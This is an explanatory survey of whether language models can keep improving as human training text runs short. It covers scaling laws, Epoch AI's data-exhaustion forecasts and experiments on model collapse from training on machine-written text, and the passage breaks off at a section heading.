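# Whether language models can keep improving by learning from one another and from the human corpus

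## How language models learn from text and what counts as improvement

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Developers train these models on text that people wrote, such as web pages, books, encyclopedias, scientific papers and program code. The human corpus is all such text available for training, and it is finite. Researchers disagree about whether progress will slow as human text runs short. Models might keep improving if developers get more out of the same text, if models write useful training text themselves, or if several AI systems converse, compete and learn from the exchange.

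### Tokens, prediction and loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Common words are usually a single token, and rare ones break into several. For example, the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides the sentence "Leiden is beautiful in summer." into seven tokens, splitting "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den" and keeping the other words and the full stop whole.

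Given some text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that appear in a sentence, each given the text before it, gives the probability of the whole sentence, so a good predictor of next tokens is also a model of sentences and documents. To write, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

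Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model begins with random parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine its predictions; large models have billions of them. At each position in the training text, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the token the writer used and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text because it already contains the correct answers. During pretraining, the model always predicts from the true preceding text, but when it is used to generate text, it also predicts from its own earlier output, including any mistakes.

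Loss measures how badly a model predicts text outside its training data, so lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens. If the model gave the next token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69, and if it gave one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. An average loss of 1.94 represents about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

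### Post-training and reward

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, which is different from answering a question. Later stages, called post-training, shape how the model behaves. Developers usually begin by training it on example conversations and worked solutions, still using next-token prediction. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Scores for tone and helpfulness often come from a second model trained on people's judgements of which answers are better. Scores for mathematics and programming can come from a verifier, which is anything that judges whether an output is right, such as a proof checker, a program test, a person or another model.

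Van Duijn and colleagues describe a common method for problems with checkable answers. The model samples several answers to a problem, a verifier gives each a reward of +1 or −1, and the procedure compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose the model samples eight answers and two are right. The average reward is −0.5, so the right answers are 1.5 above it and the wrong ones 0.5 below. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two right answers and lowers it for those in the other six. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

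Pretraining needs existing text, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a problem and a way to judge attempts at it. Judging an answer is typically easier than writing one, so researchers bring up reinforcement learning when they discuss a shortage of text. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that it is still an open question whether post-training adds much knowledge or mainly helps the model make good use of what it learned in pretraining.

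### The scaling law of 2022

How much does more text help? The best-known answer is now several years old. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed budget of computation between a larger model and more training text. Part of the result was a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates loss to model size and the amount of text:

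L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the measured losses. A/N^a is the part of the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^b is the part that comes from limited training text, and it shrinks as D grows.

E is the loss that remains when model size and training text are both unlimited. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) equates E with the entropy of language, the uncertainty in the text itself. For example, a reader who knows nothing of the family can only guess what follows "my sister's name is", and no amount of training changes that. Equating the two assumes that a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text would learn the language perfectly, which nobody can test directly.

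The published constants for the data term are B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their own model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which makes the term 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.163. (The size term for Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters is about 0.083 and E is 1.69, which gives the total of 1.94 used above.) At 14 trillion tokens the data term is about 0.086, and at 140 trillion about 0.045. The first 12.6 trillion additional tokens therefore lower the loss by roughly 0.08, and the next 126 trillion lower it by roughly 0.04. Each halving of the term takes about twelve times as much text. The loss keeps falling as text is added, but each further reduction of the same size takes far more text than the one before. The formula applies only to fresh tokens and doesn't cover what a model gains from repeated passes, which are further complete readings of the same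 text.

The published constants were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from one of the published graphs and refitted the same formula, obtaining a larger E (1.82), a larger B (about 2,085) and a larger exponent b (0.366). The results differ partly because the original fitting program stopped too early and partly because the published exponent was rounded. Writing 0.2849 as 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. With the new constants, the three values become roughly 0.075, 0.032 and 0.014. Only the shape of the curve matters here, and both fits have the same shape.

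Even the shape of the curve is somewhat uncertain for very large amounts of text. The fit used runs of up to 500 billion tokens, so the figure for 140 trillion extends the curve 280-fold. *Skaling* (2026) presents an alternative formula that, on one full set of training runs, has less than half the error of the 2022 form when predicting the effect of more text.

For years it was unclear why the exponent has the value it does. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive it, for the case where text is the limiting factor, from two statistics of the language. These are how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text. If they are right, the rate at which models improve with more text depends largely on the text itself, and a different kind of text could give a different rate.

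### Three meanings of "keep improving"

The scaling law concerns only one kind of improvement, lower loss on human text. No model can get this loss below E on average. A model that reached E would assign each continuation, including false ones, the exact probability that people would write it. Predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Someone can write "8051 = 83 × 97" after multiplying two small numbers, but a model given only "8051 =" must factor 8051 to predict the rest.

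A second kind of improvement is higher scores on tasks with checkable answers, such as examination questions, mathematical problems and programs that must pass tests. Lower loss and higher scores often come together. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size of Gopher and was trained with the same amount of computation on four times as much text. It scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, more than 7 points above Gopher. But lower loss does not guarantee higher scores, because loss averages over all tokens, and the digit that decides a calculation counts for no more than a comma. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) describes loss as a possibly imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks, and reports that Hoffmann and colleagues also checked their conclusions on a range of such tasks for this reason.

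The two measures can even move in opposite directions. When a model writes, developers commonly exclude its least likely tokens, a practice known as truncation, to keep the text coherent. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) points out that truncation raises the loss, because people sometimes use the unlikely words and the truncated model gives them zero probability. A model can therefore write better by most readers' standards while covering less of what people write.

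Test scores are also imperfect evidence of improvement. If the training text includes the test questions, a high score may reflect memorization. Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. A model that used to solve a problem once in a hundred tries and now solves it every time is much more useful, but it could already solve the problem before.

A third kind of improvement is producing knowledge that no person had, such as a proof of an open conjecture or a correct prediction about a material that nobody has made. Neither of the other measures tests for this directly, because held-out human text contains what people have already written and most examinations ask questions that somebody can already answer. In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) ask whether models can surpass human performance if human intelligence permanently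 limits the supervision they receive. Some verifiers avoid this limit, as when a proof checker accepts a proof that no one has written before, but most subjects have no comparable verifier.

Evidence for one kind of improvement is therefore not necessarily evidence for another. A falling loss does not establish that a model will make discoveries, and even a severe shortage of human text would not show that scores on mathematical problems must stop rising.

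### Text from models and conversation between models

Synthetic data is training text that a model writes from scratch or rewrites from a human source. Developers use it at every stage of training, for example as documents in pretraining and as worked solutions in post-training.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, which is usually stronger. If developers have access to the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, they can train the student to match them, so the student also learns which alternatives were nearly as likely. If they have only the teacher's text, distillation is ordinary next-token training on that text. A gain from distillation shows that the student has moved closer to the teacher's performance, but does not by itself show that the best available model has improved.

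Models can also form a chain, in which each model's output trains the next. Each round is called a generation, a slightly confusing term because the same literature also uses it for the act of producing text.

Multi-agent training updates the weights of one or more models on data from exchanges between several models or roles. One model may play all the roles, and when it plays against copies of itself or sets them tasks, this is called self-play. In an example from Van Duijn and colleagues, a task proposer invents a forecasting tool, a user who wants to know whether to take an umbrella to Leiden this weekend, and the right answer. An actor calls the tool, reads the simulated forecast and replies. A verifier checks that the call was well formed and that the reply agrees with the forecast. Developers keep the exchanges that pass and train a model on them.

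A conversation between language models changes none of them unless they are then trained on it. Suppose three models debate a question and reach a better answer than any of them gave alone. Their weights are the same afterwards, so if someone asks them a similar question the next day, they start from where they started before. Developers can save notes from the debate and include them in the models' input next time, which may help, but then the improvement is in the notes. Training on the debate changes the weights, so a model may do better without the other models or the notes.

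Yang and colleagues distinguish refining answers in use, which leaves the parameters unchanged, from optimizing the model itself. They count a process as self-improvement only if it runs without continuous human supervision and each round builds on the last, though it may use teachers, verifiers and other outside components. Success in use is still relevant to training because, if a group of models reliably answers better than one of its members, the group's answers are better material for that member to learn from. Only a training experiment can show whether the member does learn from them and whether the gain survives a second and third round.

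### Five views

Researchers hold five main views on whether language models can keep improving by learning from one another and from human text, and some hold more than one. The first is that the supply of human text sets a limit, because each additional token improves a model less and the tokens run out. The second is that training on machine-written text degrades models, which lose quality or variety over successive generations. Many developers of synthetic data hold a third, more hopeful view, that models can extend the human corpus by rewriting human sources if developers select the results carefully. The fourth is more ambitious, and holds that AI systems can produce the knowledge later models learn from by talking to, competing with and criticizing one another. The fifth is that lasting improvement, however the models are arranged, requires outside information from experiments, program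 tests, proof checkers or people.

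## The view that the supply of human text sets a limit

The computing power used to train models grows much faster than the amount of text people write. People who hold this view conclude that pretraining will run short of text and that its gains will then fade. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this case in a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. According to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he argued that data is not growing "because we have but one internet", called it "the fossil fuel of AI" and added that "we've hit peak data".

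Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, have tried to predict when the supply of human text will run out. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) made a first estimate in *Will we run out of data?*, and Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised it heavily under the same title.

The argument is that demand for training text is growing faster than the supply. Under the scaling law of 2022, a developer with more computing power gets the best result by enlarging the model and the training text together, so a hundredfold increase in computation calls for about ten times as much text. In the years up to 2024, the amount of text used for the largest models grew about 2.4-fold a year. In the 2022 estimate, the stock of text grew by only about 7 per cent a year, because it depends on the size of the population and how many people are online.

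Hiring people to write more text would barely help. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and that their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, already holds roughly that much text.

### How much text there is

The 2024 estimate begins with the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list. To estimate its size, the researchers took the number of pages Google reports for a word and divided it by the share of pages containing that word in a large sample of web text. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand in the sample and Google reports 250 million pages, the index holds about 250 billion pages. They repeated this for 100 words, ranging from common to rare, and got a median of 250 billion pages,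 with a 95 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The result depends on Google's counts, which are about twice as high in the programming interface the researchers used as they are on the ordinary search page.

The indexed web contains about 510 trillion tokens, or some 2,000 per page. Much of this text is too poor to train on, so Villalobos and colleagues assume that 10 to 40 per cent would pass a developer's quality filters. A model can also keep learning from the same text over several readings, although it learns less each time, and they treat this as multiplying the stock by up to five.

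The result is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Simple multiplication gives nearly the same range, since 10 per cent of 510 trillion, doubled for repetition, is about 100 trillion, and 40 per cent, multiplied by five for repetition, is about 1,000 trillion. The effective stock includes repeated reading, so the distinct text behind it is much smaller, roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens.

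### When developers would use all of it

Villalobos and colleagues project demand in two ways and give each equal weight. One simply continues the past growth in training sets. The other starts from a forecast of computing power and asks how much text the best use of that power would require:

D = √(20C/6)

C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and D and N are the numbers of training tokens and parameters, as in the scaling law. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C = 6ND. Hoffmann and colleagues found that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best result for a given amount of computation, so N = D/20. Substituting for N and solving for D gives the formula. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would therefore need about 400 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI expected developers to reach that scale in 2028. The second projection slows after about 2030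 because electricity, chip production and money limit how fast computing power can grow.

The median date for full use of the stock is 2028, with an 80 per cent interval of 2026 to 2032. The median is consistent with growth from the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3 in the spring of 2024, since at 2.4-fold growth a year, training sets would reach 400 trillion tokens in a little under four years. The range of dates is fairly narrow, even though the size of the stock is so uncertain, because growth at that rate would use up a stock ten times larger only about 2.6 years later.

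The date comes sooner if developers train small models on unusually large amounts of text. A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of computation during training, but developers also pay for computation whenever someone uses the model. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so many developers overtrain them, meaning they use more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about ten times that ratio, and the 8-billion-parameter version on nearly a hundred times.

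Increasing the ratio of text to model size fivefold, with the same computation, requires about 2.2 (√5) times as much text, because the model shrinks by the same factor. That brings the date forward by a year, to 2027. A hundredfold increase in the ratio requires ten times as much text and would have brought the date forward to 2025. Epoch AI built a simple model of developers' costs and revenues and found that overtraining by as much as a hundredfold might be profitable.

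### Why the estimate changed

In 2022 the researchers thought useful text would run out much sooner. They assumed that developers needed high-quality text, such as books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and selected web pages. They estimated the amount of text in digitized books, public code and scientific papers, and assumed that these made up 30 to 50 per cent of all high-quality text. This gave a total of about 9 trillion words, with a range from 4.6 to 17 trillion, which they expected developers to use up between 2023 and 2027. They expected low-quality text, which was far more plentiful, to last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

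Epoch AI attributes the change to two findings by other researchers. The first is that carefully filtered web text trains models at least as well as curated collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold. The second is that models can be trained on the same text several times without much harm, which raised it by a further factor of two to five. Together, these findings raise the earlier figure of about 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, which accounts for most of the increase.

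The 2022 forecast was right in one sense, because training sets did outgrow its estimate of nine trillion words of high-quality text. That is about 11 trillion tokens, and Llama 3's training set was already larger in 2024. Developers passed the estimate by using web text that had been classed as low quality. The size of the usable stock depends partly on technique, much as oil reserves grow when drilling improves. Better filtering or better use of repeated text could raise the estimate again, but the total amount of text on the web is harder to increase.

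The 2024 figures were still on Epoch AI's website in May 2026. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, repeats the range from 2026 to 2032, as Data Stewards notes in a commentary.

### How much text developers use now

The largest disclosed training sets are still far smaller than 300 trillion tokens. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion tokens of text, images and video. The Decoder gives 33 trillion for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, and Xiaomi reports 27 trillion for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. These sets amount to between 9 and 13 per cent of the effective stock. DeepSeek's set amounts to between a sixth and two-thirds of the distinct text that would pass a quality filter.

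Disclosed training sets have also grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have taken them from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to about 86 trillion by April 2026. DeepSeek's 33 trillion implies growth of about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, disclosed sets would reach 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2031, near the late end of the forecast range.

Token counts also overstate how much human text a developer has used. Arcee AI trained its Trinity Large model on 17 trillion tokens, but models had written more than 8 trillion of them for that training. At most about 9 trillion can be human text, which is less than Llama 3's total two years earlier. Some developers also draw on the same sources. *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion tokens, roughly 70 per cent of them from collections that NVIDIA had released publicly.

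Growth may have slowed because developers are already short of good text, in which case the limit takes effect gradually, well before anyone has used the whole stock. Or developers may have found that spending on other parts of training brings larger gains, in which case a lack of text isn't holding them back. The disclosed figures don't settle this, because they leave out many of the most capable models. Villalobos and colleagues had to infer from estimates of training computation that models such as GPT-4 used about 13 trillion tokens. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* page lists the amount of training text as undisclosed, even though Meta released the model's weights in August 2026.

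### Legal access, private text and other kinds of data

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens covers public text, whether or not developers have permission to train on it. Website owners can ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to skip their sites, and Common Crawl has an opt-out protocol for this. If many owners of well-written sites opt out, developers lose more usable text than they would from the same number of average pages, because quality filters would keep more of it.

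Developers also buy access to data. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI and Google were racing to secure high-quality sources and sometimes paying for them. DeepSeek lists licensed third-party data alongside public data, but does not name the datasets or licensors in its V4 report.

Courts have begun to decide what text developers may take without paying. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled, in a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic, that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The ruling makes some text more expensive to obtain, but developers can still obtain it.

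Private text could extend the supply. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook together hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens, and that messaging services such as WhatsApp hold a similar amount. Facebook holds about 100 trillion, from roughly ten years of posts and comments by some three billion users. Together with the indexed web, the total could reach 3,000 trillion tokens. That would delay full use of the supply by only about a year and a half, and developers probably couldn't use most of the private text. Training on private messages would be a serious breach of privacy, social media text is on average worse than web text, and competing companies control the different platforms. Meta does train on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's conversations with its AI assistant, but says it leaves out posts meant for a restricted audience.

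OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* argues that data is not exhausted, because AI systems' use of data is becoming more dynamic and more private. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that no data is left, but a weaker one to the forecast, which concerns public human text and already considers the private supply.

Images and video are another possible source of training data. Villalobos and colleagues count an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens, and at that rate they find the existing stocks too small to prevent a shortage. Scientific measurements are far more plentiful. One forecast they cite expected genomics to produce between 2 and 40 million terabytes a year by 2025. But Epoch AI excluded such data from the estimate because nobody had shown that a language model learns much about language or reasoning from it.

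### What a shortage would cost

Progress in pretraining could continue after developers had used all the text. They could train larger models on the same text, which would lower the part of the loss that comes from limited model size. Epoch AI calculates that, with 300 trillion tokens, this could bring gains equivalent to those from up to another hundredfold increase in computation before they level off.

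The scaling law also gives an estimate of how much developers would gain from more text. With the published constants, the part of the loss that comes from limited text is about 0.067 at 33 trillion tokens and 0.036 at 300 trillion. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, it is about 0.024 and 0.010. An unlimited supply of similar text could therefore lower the loss by no more than 0.01 to 0.04 beyond what 300 trillion tokens would achieve. The formula is uncertain at this scale and loss is an imperfect proxy for performance, but if these figures are roughly right, developers will get most of the benefit of more text before they run out of it.

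This weakens the claim that running out would be a sudden setback, but it supports the broader claim that collecting more human text of the same kind cannot drive progress for much longer. Villalobos and colleagues accept the broader claim but are still fairly optimistic. They expect developers to get past the shortage by using model-written text, other kinds of data and methods that learn more from less, though they admit that this part of their argument is mostly qualitative.

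Sutskever's later remarks are also more cautious than his talk. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that data is "very clearly finite" and that pretraining will run out of it "at some point", whereas a year earlier he had said the peak had already come. He added that Google appeared to have found a way to get more out of pretraining for its Gemini models, and that developers reportedly now spend more computation on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. He based both points on Twitter posts. He concluded that the field needs new ideas more than greater scale. He has an interest in that conclusion, since his company, SSI, has raised less money than its largest rivals and hopes to succeed by working differently.

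### Why continued progress does not refute the view

The forecast range began in 2026, and AI systems are still improving quickly. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single score, and in September 2026 the institute estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the shortage of text had already stopped progress in general, the index should have flattened.

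The index cannot show whether pretraining is slowing, because it measures finished systems, whose scores also reflect reinforcement learning, longer reasoning before an answer and better training methods. Research that Villalobos and colleagues cite found that better methods alone cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by about 60 per cent a year. The index could keep rising at the same rate while the gains from pretraining shrank, if these other gains grew enough to compensate.

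The forecast doesn't imply that these models should have stopped improving by now, because its range runs to 2032 and the disclosed training sets contain only about a tenth of the effective stock. A better test would compare successive models straight after pretraining, on the same held-out human text and with known amounts of distinct training text. If the loss kept falling as fast as before while the supply of new human text did not grow, that would count strongly against the view. If the loss levelled off while the index kept rising, pretraining would have reached its limit and the progress would be coming from elsewhere. The companies that could run this test, those with the most capable models, rarely disclose how much text they train on.

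## The view that training on machine-written text degrades models

If people write too little text to meet demand, developers can have models write more. Some researchers argue that this makes matters worse, because a model trained on another model's output inherits its errors and omissions, adds new ones and passes them all on. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" for this process in a 2023 preprint and used it again in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They are concerned about accidental as well as deliberate use of synthetic data, because people post model-written text on the web and developers collect web pages for training.

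Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare content in the original data. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied. Early collapse is easy to miss because average scores depend mostly on common content.

### Three sources of error

Finite samples are the main source of error. A model's output is a sample of what it could write, and rare content may be missing from that sample by chance. This error would vanish with an infinite sample.

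A model has limited expressiveness when no setting of its parameters can match the data exactly. For example, a single bell curve cannot represent data with two separate peaks, however much data there is. On its own, this error arises only in the first generation, because a second bell curve can match the output of the first perfectly.

The remaining errors come from imperfect learning. The training method may favour some solutions over others, or the developer may have chosen a poor objective. These errors would persist even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

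A more powerful model doesn't necessarily help. It can fit the original data more closely, but it can also fit the noise in a particular sample and pass that noise on to models trained on its output.

### A rare phrase and a bell curve

Finite samples can cause collapse even without the other errors. Suppose a phrase has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a model writes 10,000 phrases. The chance that the phrase never appears is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 0.37. If the next model learns by counting phrases in that sample, it gives the missing phrase a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain can recover it. If the phrase happens to appear twice, the next model makes it twice as common as it should be. Frequencies drift up and down at random, but a phrase that reaches zero stays there. Shumailov and colleagues show that such a chain always ends with a single item repeated forever.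 (Real language models do more than count, and can give some probability to a phrase they have never met if they have learned its parts.)

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) showed in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the time to lose a word is roughly proportional to the number of times it occurred in the original corpus. By their formula, a word that occurred once has about a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten generations and a 2 per cent chance of surviving a hundred. A word that occurred 100 times is almost certain to survive ten generations and has about an 86 per cent chance of surviving a hundred. They consider this loss slow, which is true for common words but not for rare ones. Every large corpus contains many words and phrases that occur only once, so a larger corpus only shifts the early losses to rarer content.

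A second example shows how variety shrinks. We draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution, fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 numbers from that one, and repeat. Maximum likelihood means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The estimated variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. This is never larger than their average squared distance from the true mean, so the estimate is too small on average, at 99 per cent of the true variance. After 100 generations the average variance is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, of the original. Half of these chains of generations keep less than about 13 per cent of the original variance, but a few with unusually large variance raise the average.

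Statisticians usually correct the estimate by dividing by 99 instead of 100. The average variance then stays constant, but half the chains still fall below about 36 per cent of their starting variance after 100 generations. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction the variance eventually shrinks to zero. According to Suresh and colleagues, this takes roughly as many generations as there are samples in each generation, so a chain with a million samples per generation would need about a million generations. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) likewise reports that bias in the estimates worsens the collapse and that removing it slows the process.

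### The experiment with a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a pretrained Meta model with 125 million parameters. They first trained it further (fine-tuned it) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then divided the text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next model on these continuations, so each artificial dataset was as large as the original. They continued to the ninth generation and ran each version of the experiment five times.

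They measured the results in perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. The model's perplexity on the Wikipedia text was 115 before fine-tuning. In the version that kept no original data and used five passes of training, perplexity rose from 20 to 28 over the generations, an increase in loss of about 0.34. The other version used ten passes and included a random tenth of the original data in every generation's training. The researchers describe the degradation there as minor and show it in a graph without giving a figure.

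The direction of this result is clearer than its size, because the paper also gives a perplexity of 34 for the model fine-tuned on real text and does not explain how this fits with the 20. Even a perplexity of 28 is far better than 115, so the later models learned much of the task from machine-written text.

The sample outputs look worse than the averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about Revival architecture but muddled the dates. The next model placed a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. By the fifth generation the continuation had become a list of languages, and by the ninth a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

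Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model to measure how probable the later models' text was. Later generations wrote more of the sequences that were likely under the first model, but also some that it would never have produced. Their output had become narrower and had picked up new errors. Repetitive text was not the cause, because when the researchers penalized repetition, the later models did even worse, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

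The researchers probably sped up the losses by generating text with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations (five in this case) and picks the most probable. This leaves out unusual wording more often than random sampling does.

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned from human text. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch and colleagues (2023) instead trained each language model from scratch, which they believe nobody had done before in a loop where models learn from the output of earlier models. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* summarizes their result as a loss of diversity that ends in collapse to a single point.

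### Images

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models go MAD*, found similar damage in image generators. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, a name modelled on mad cow disease. Across training loops, they varied whether the real images were fixed or fresh and whether they favoured quality over diversity when choosing the generated ones. Without enough fresh real images in every generation, either quality or diversity declined. Rice University's *Breaking MAD* reproduces faces from the first, third, fifth and ninth generations, in which a faint cross-hatched pattern grows steadily stronger. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) formally defines the disorder as an expected distance from the real data that increases with each generation.

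### How the loss of rare content changes the scaling law

Under the 2022 scaling law, more text always lowers the loss, though by less and less. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Tale of Tails* that model-written text eventually stops helping, because it lacks the rare content that larger datasets would otherwise add.

Their simplest case is a learner that memorizes every item it meets and fails on all others. The items follow a power law, as words in natural language roughly do, so the i-th most common has a probability proportional to i^−β, with β greater than 1. If the learner trains on T items written by a model that never produces anything rarer than the k-th most common item, its error on the original data is, leaving out constant factors,

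error ≈ T^−c + k^−(β−1), where c = 1 − 1/β

The first term shrinks as the learner gets more data, but the second doesn't depend on T, so the error can't fall below it. If β = 1.5, a value the researchers use in their simulations, and the model writes only the 10,000 most common items, the second term is 0.01. With a million training items, the first term is also 0.01, for a total of 0.02. A thousand times more machine-written data lowers the total only to 0.011, whereas the same increase in human data would lower the error from 0.01 to 0.001.

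Truncation imposes the cut-off deliberately, but a finite training set also produces one. A training set of T₀ items rarely includes anything with a probability much below 1/T₀, and this alone puts the floor at about T₀^−c. If these assumptions held for language, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens could not supply what those tokens lacked, however many more it generated.

Each further generation adds a term of the same size, so after n generations the error is about T^−c + nT₀^−c. When all the datasets are equally large, the ninth generation's error is ten times that of a model trained on the same amount of human data. Performance declines steadily, much less abruptly than the word "collapse" suggests.

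A weakness of this theory is that its learner cannot generalize. Language models routinely handle sentences that were not in their training data, so the floor may be lower for them or take a different form. Dohmatob and colleagues therefore ran two experiments with real networks. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text and then on text from successive generations of models, and report that the results agree with the theory. They also trained a small network to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It learned new divisors in bursts as the number of correct examples grew. When the examples came from a model trained on 300,000 pairs, its progress tapered off and some of these abilities never appeared. Training on model output can therefore harm performance on tasks with checkable answers as well as raise the loss on human text.

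Theorists have reached different conclusions about mixtures of human and machine data. In the memorizing model, even a small share of human data eventually ends the plateau. But *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that in regression, the task of predicting numbers from examples, as little as one synthetic item in a thousand can stop larger training sets from helping.

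### What disappears first

Later studies have looked for signs of early collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists several from the literature. The most common tokens become more probable, the number of distinct word sequences falls, and performance on rare names and topics declines early. Grammar seems to last longer. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models kept writing fluently after their factual accuracy had begun to fall. The paper's own small fine-tuning test used text that had been through only one generation, and it found no loss of accuracy from the machine-written part.

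Shumailov and colleagues warn that low-probability events often concern marginalized groups, so losing rare content could make models less fair. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether repeated training on machine-written text strengthens stereotypes about gender and occupation. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies split equally among 28 professions. In each of five further rounds, a model wrote a new set of biographies, and the next round of training used only that set.

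The experiments varied how the model wrote biographies and where each round of training started. The model either continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography or wrote a new one after reading three human examples. Each round of training either continued from the previous round's model or restarted from an earlier one, in which case only the text carried over between rounds. A separate run kept training on the human biographies.

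To measure bias, they had the model choose between a person's true profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. For each of 28 professions, they compared its accuracy on men's and women's biographies, then took the root mean square of the differences as the overall gap. They also tracked general knowledge with MMLU. Before the model trained on any machine-written text, the gap was 13.2 percentage points and the MMLU score was 42.1 per cent. Four further rounds of training changed them as follows.

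| Training text and method | Gender gap (points) | MMLU (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Human biographies | 12.6 | 34.6 |
| Continuations, carrying on | 20.4 | 33.8 |
| New biographies, carrying on | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| Continuations, restarting | 18.3 | 39.3 |
| New biographies, restarting | 19.7 | 39.4 |

The MMLU score also fell in the human-only run, almost as far as in the run with continuations, so most of that decline probably came from training repeatedly on a small set of biographies. The gender gap, however, stayed between 11 and 13 points in the human-only run and rose well above that in three of the four machine-text runs. In the fourth, it reached 18.8 points in the second round and then fell almost to where it began.

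Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before general performance declines. Their best evidence is the first round of the run that restarted and used continuations, where the gap rose from 13.2 to 17.5 points while the MMLU score didn't change. They also point out that perplexity improved (from 16.1 to 10.6 in one run) as bias grew. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, so the improvement shows only that the text had become easier to predict.

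Changes for single professions are large but noisy. In the run that carried on with continuations, the model was 9 points better at recognizing women nurses than men nurses at the start, and 43 points better after five rounds. This would fit the theory, since men are a small minority of the nurses in the data. But in one of the restarting runs, the same gap went from 8 points to 49 and then down to 12 in three consecutive rounds.

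### The assumptions behind these results

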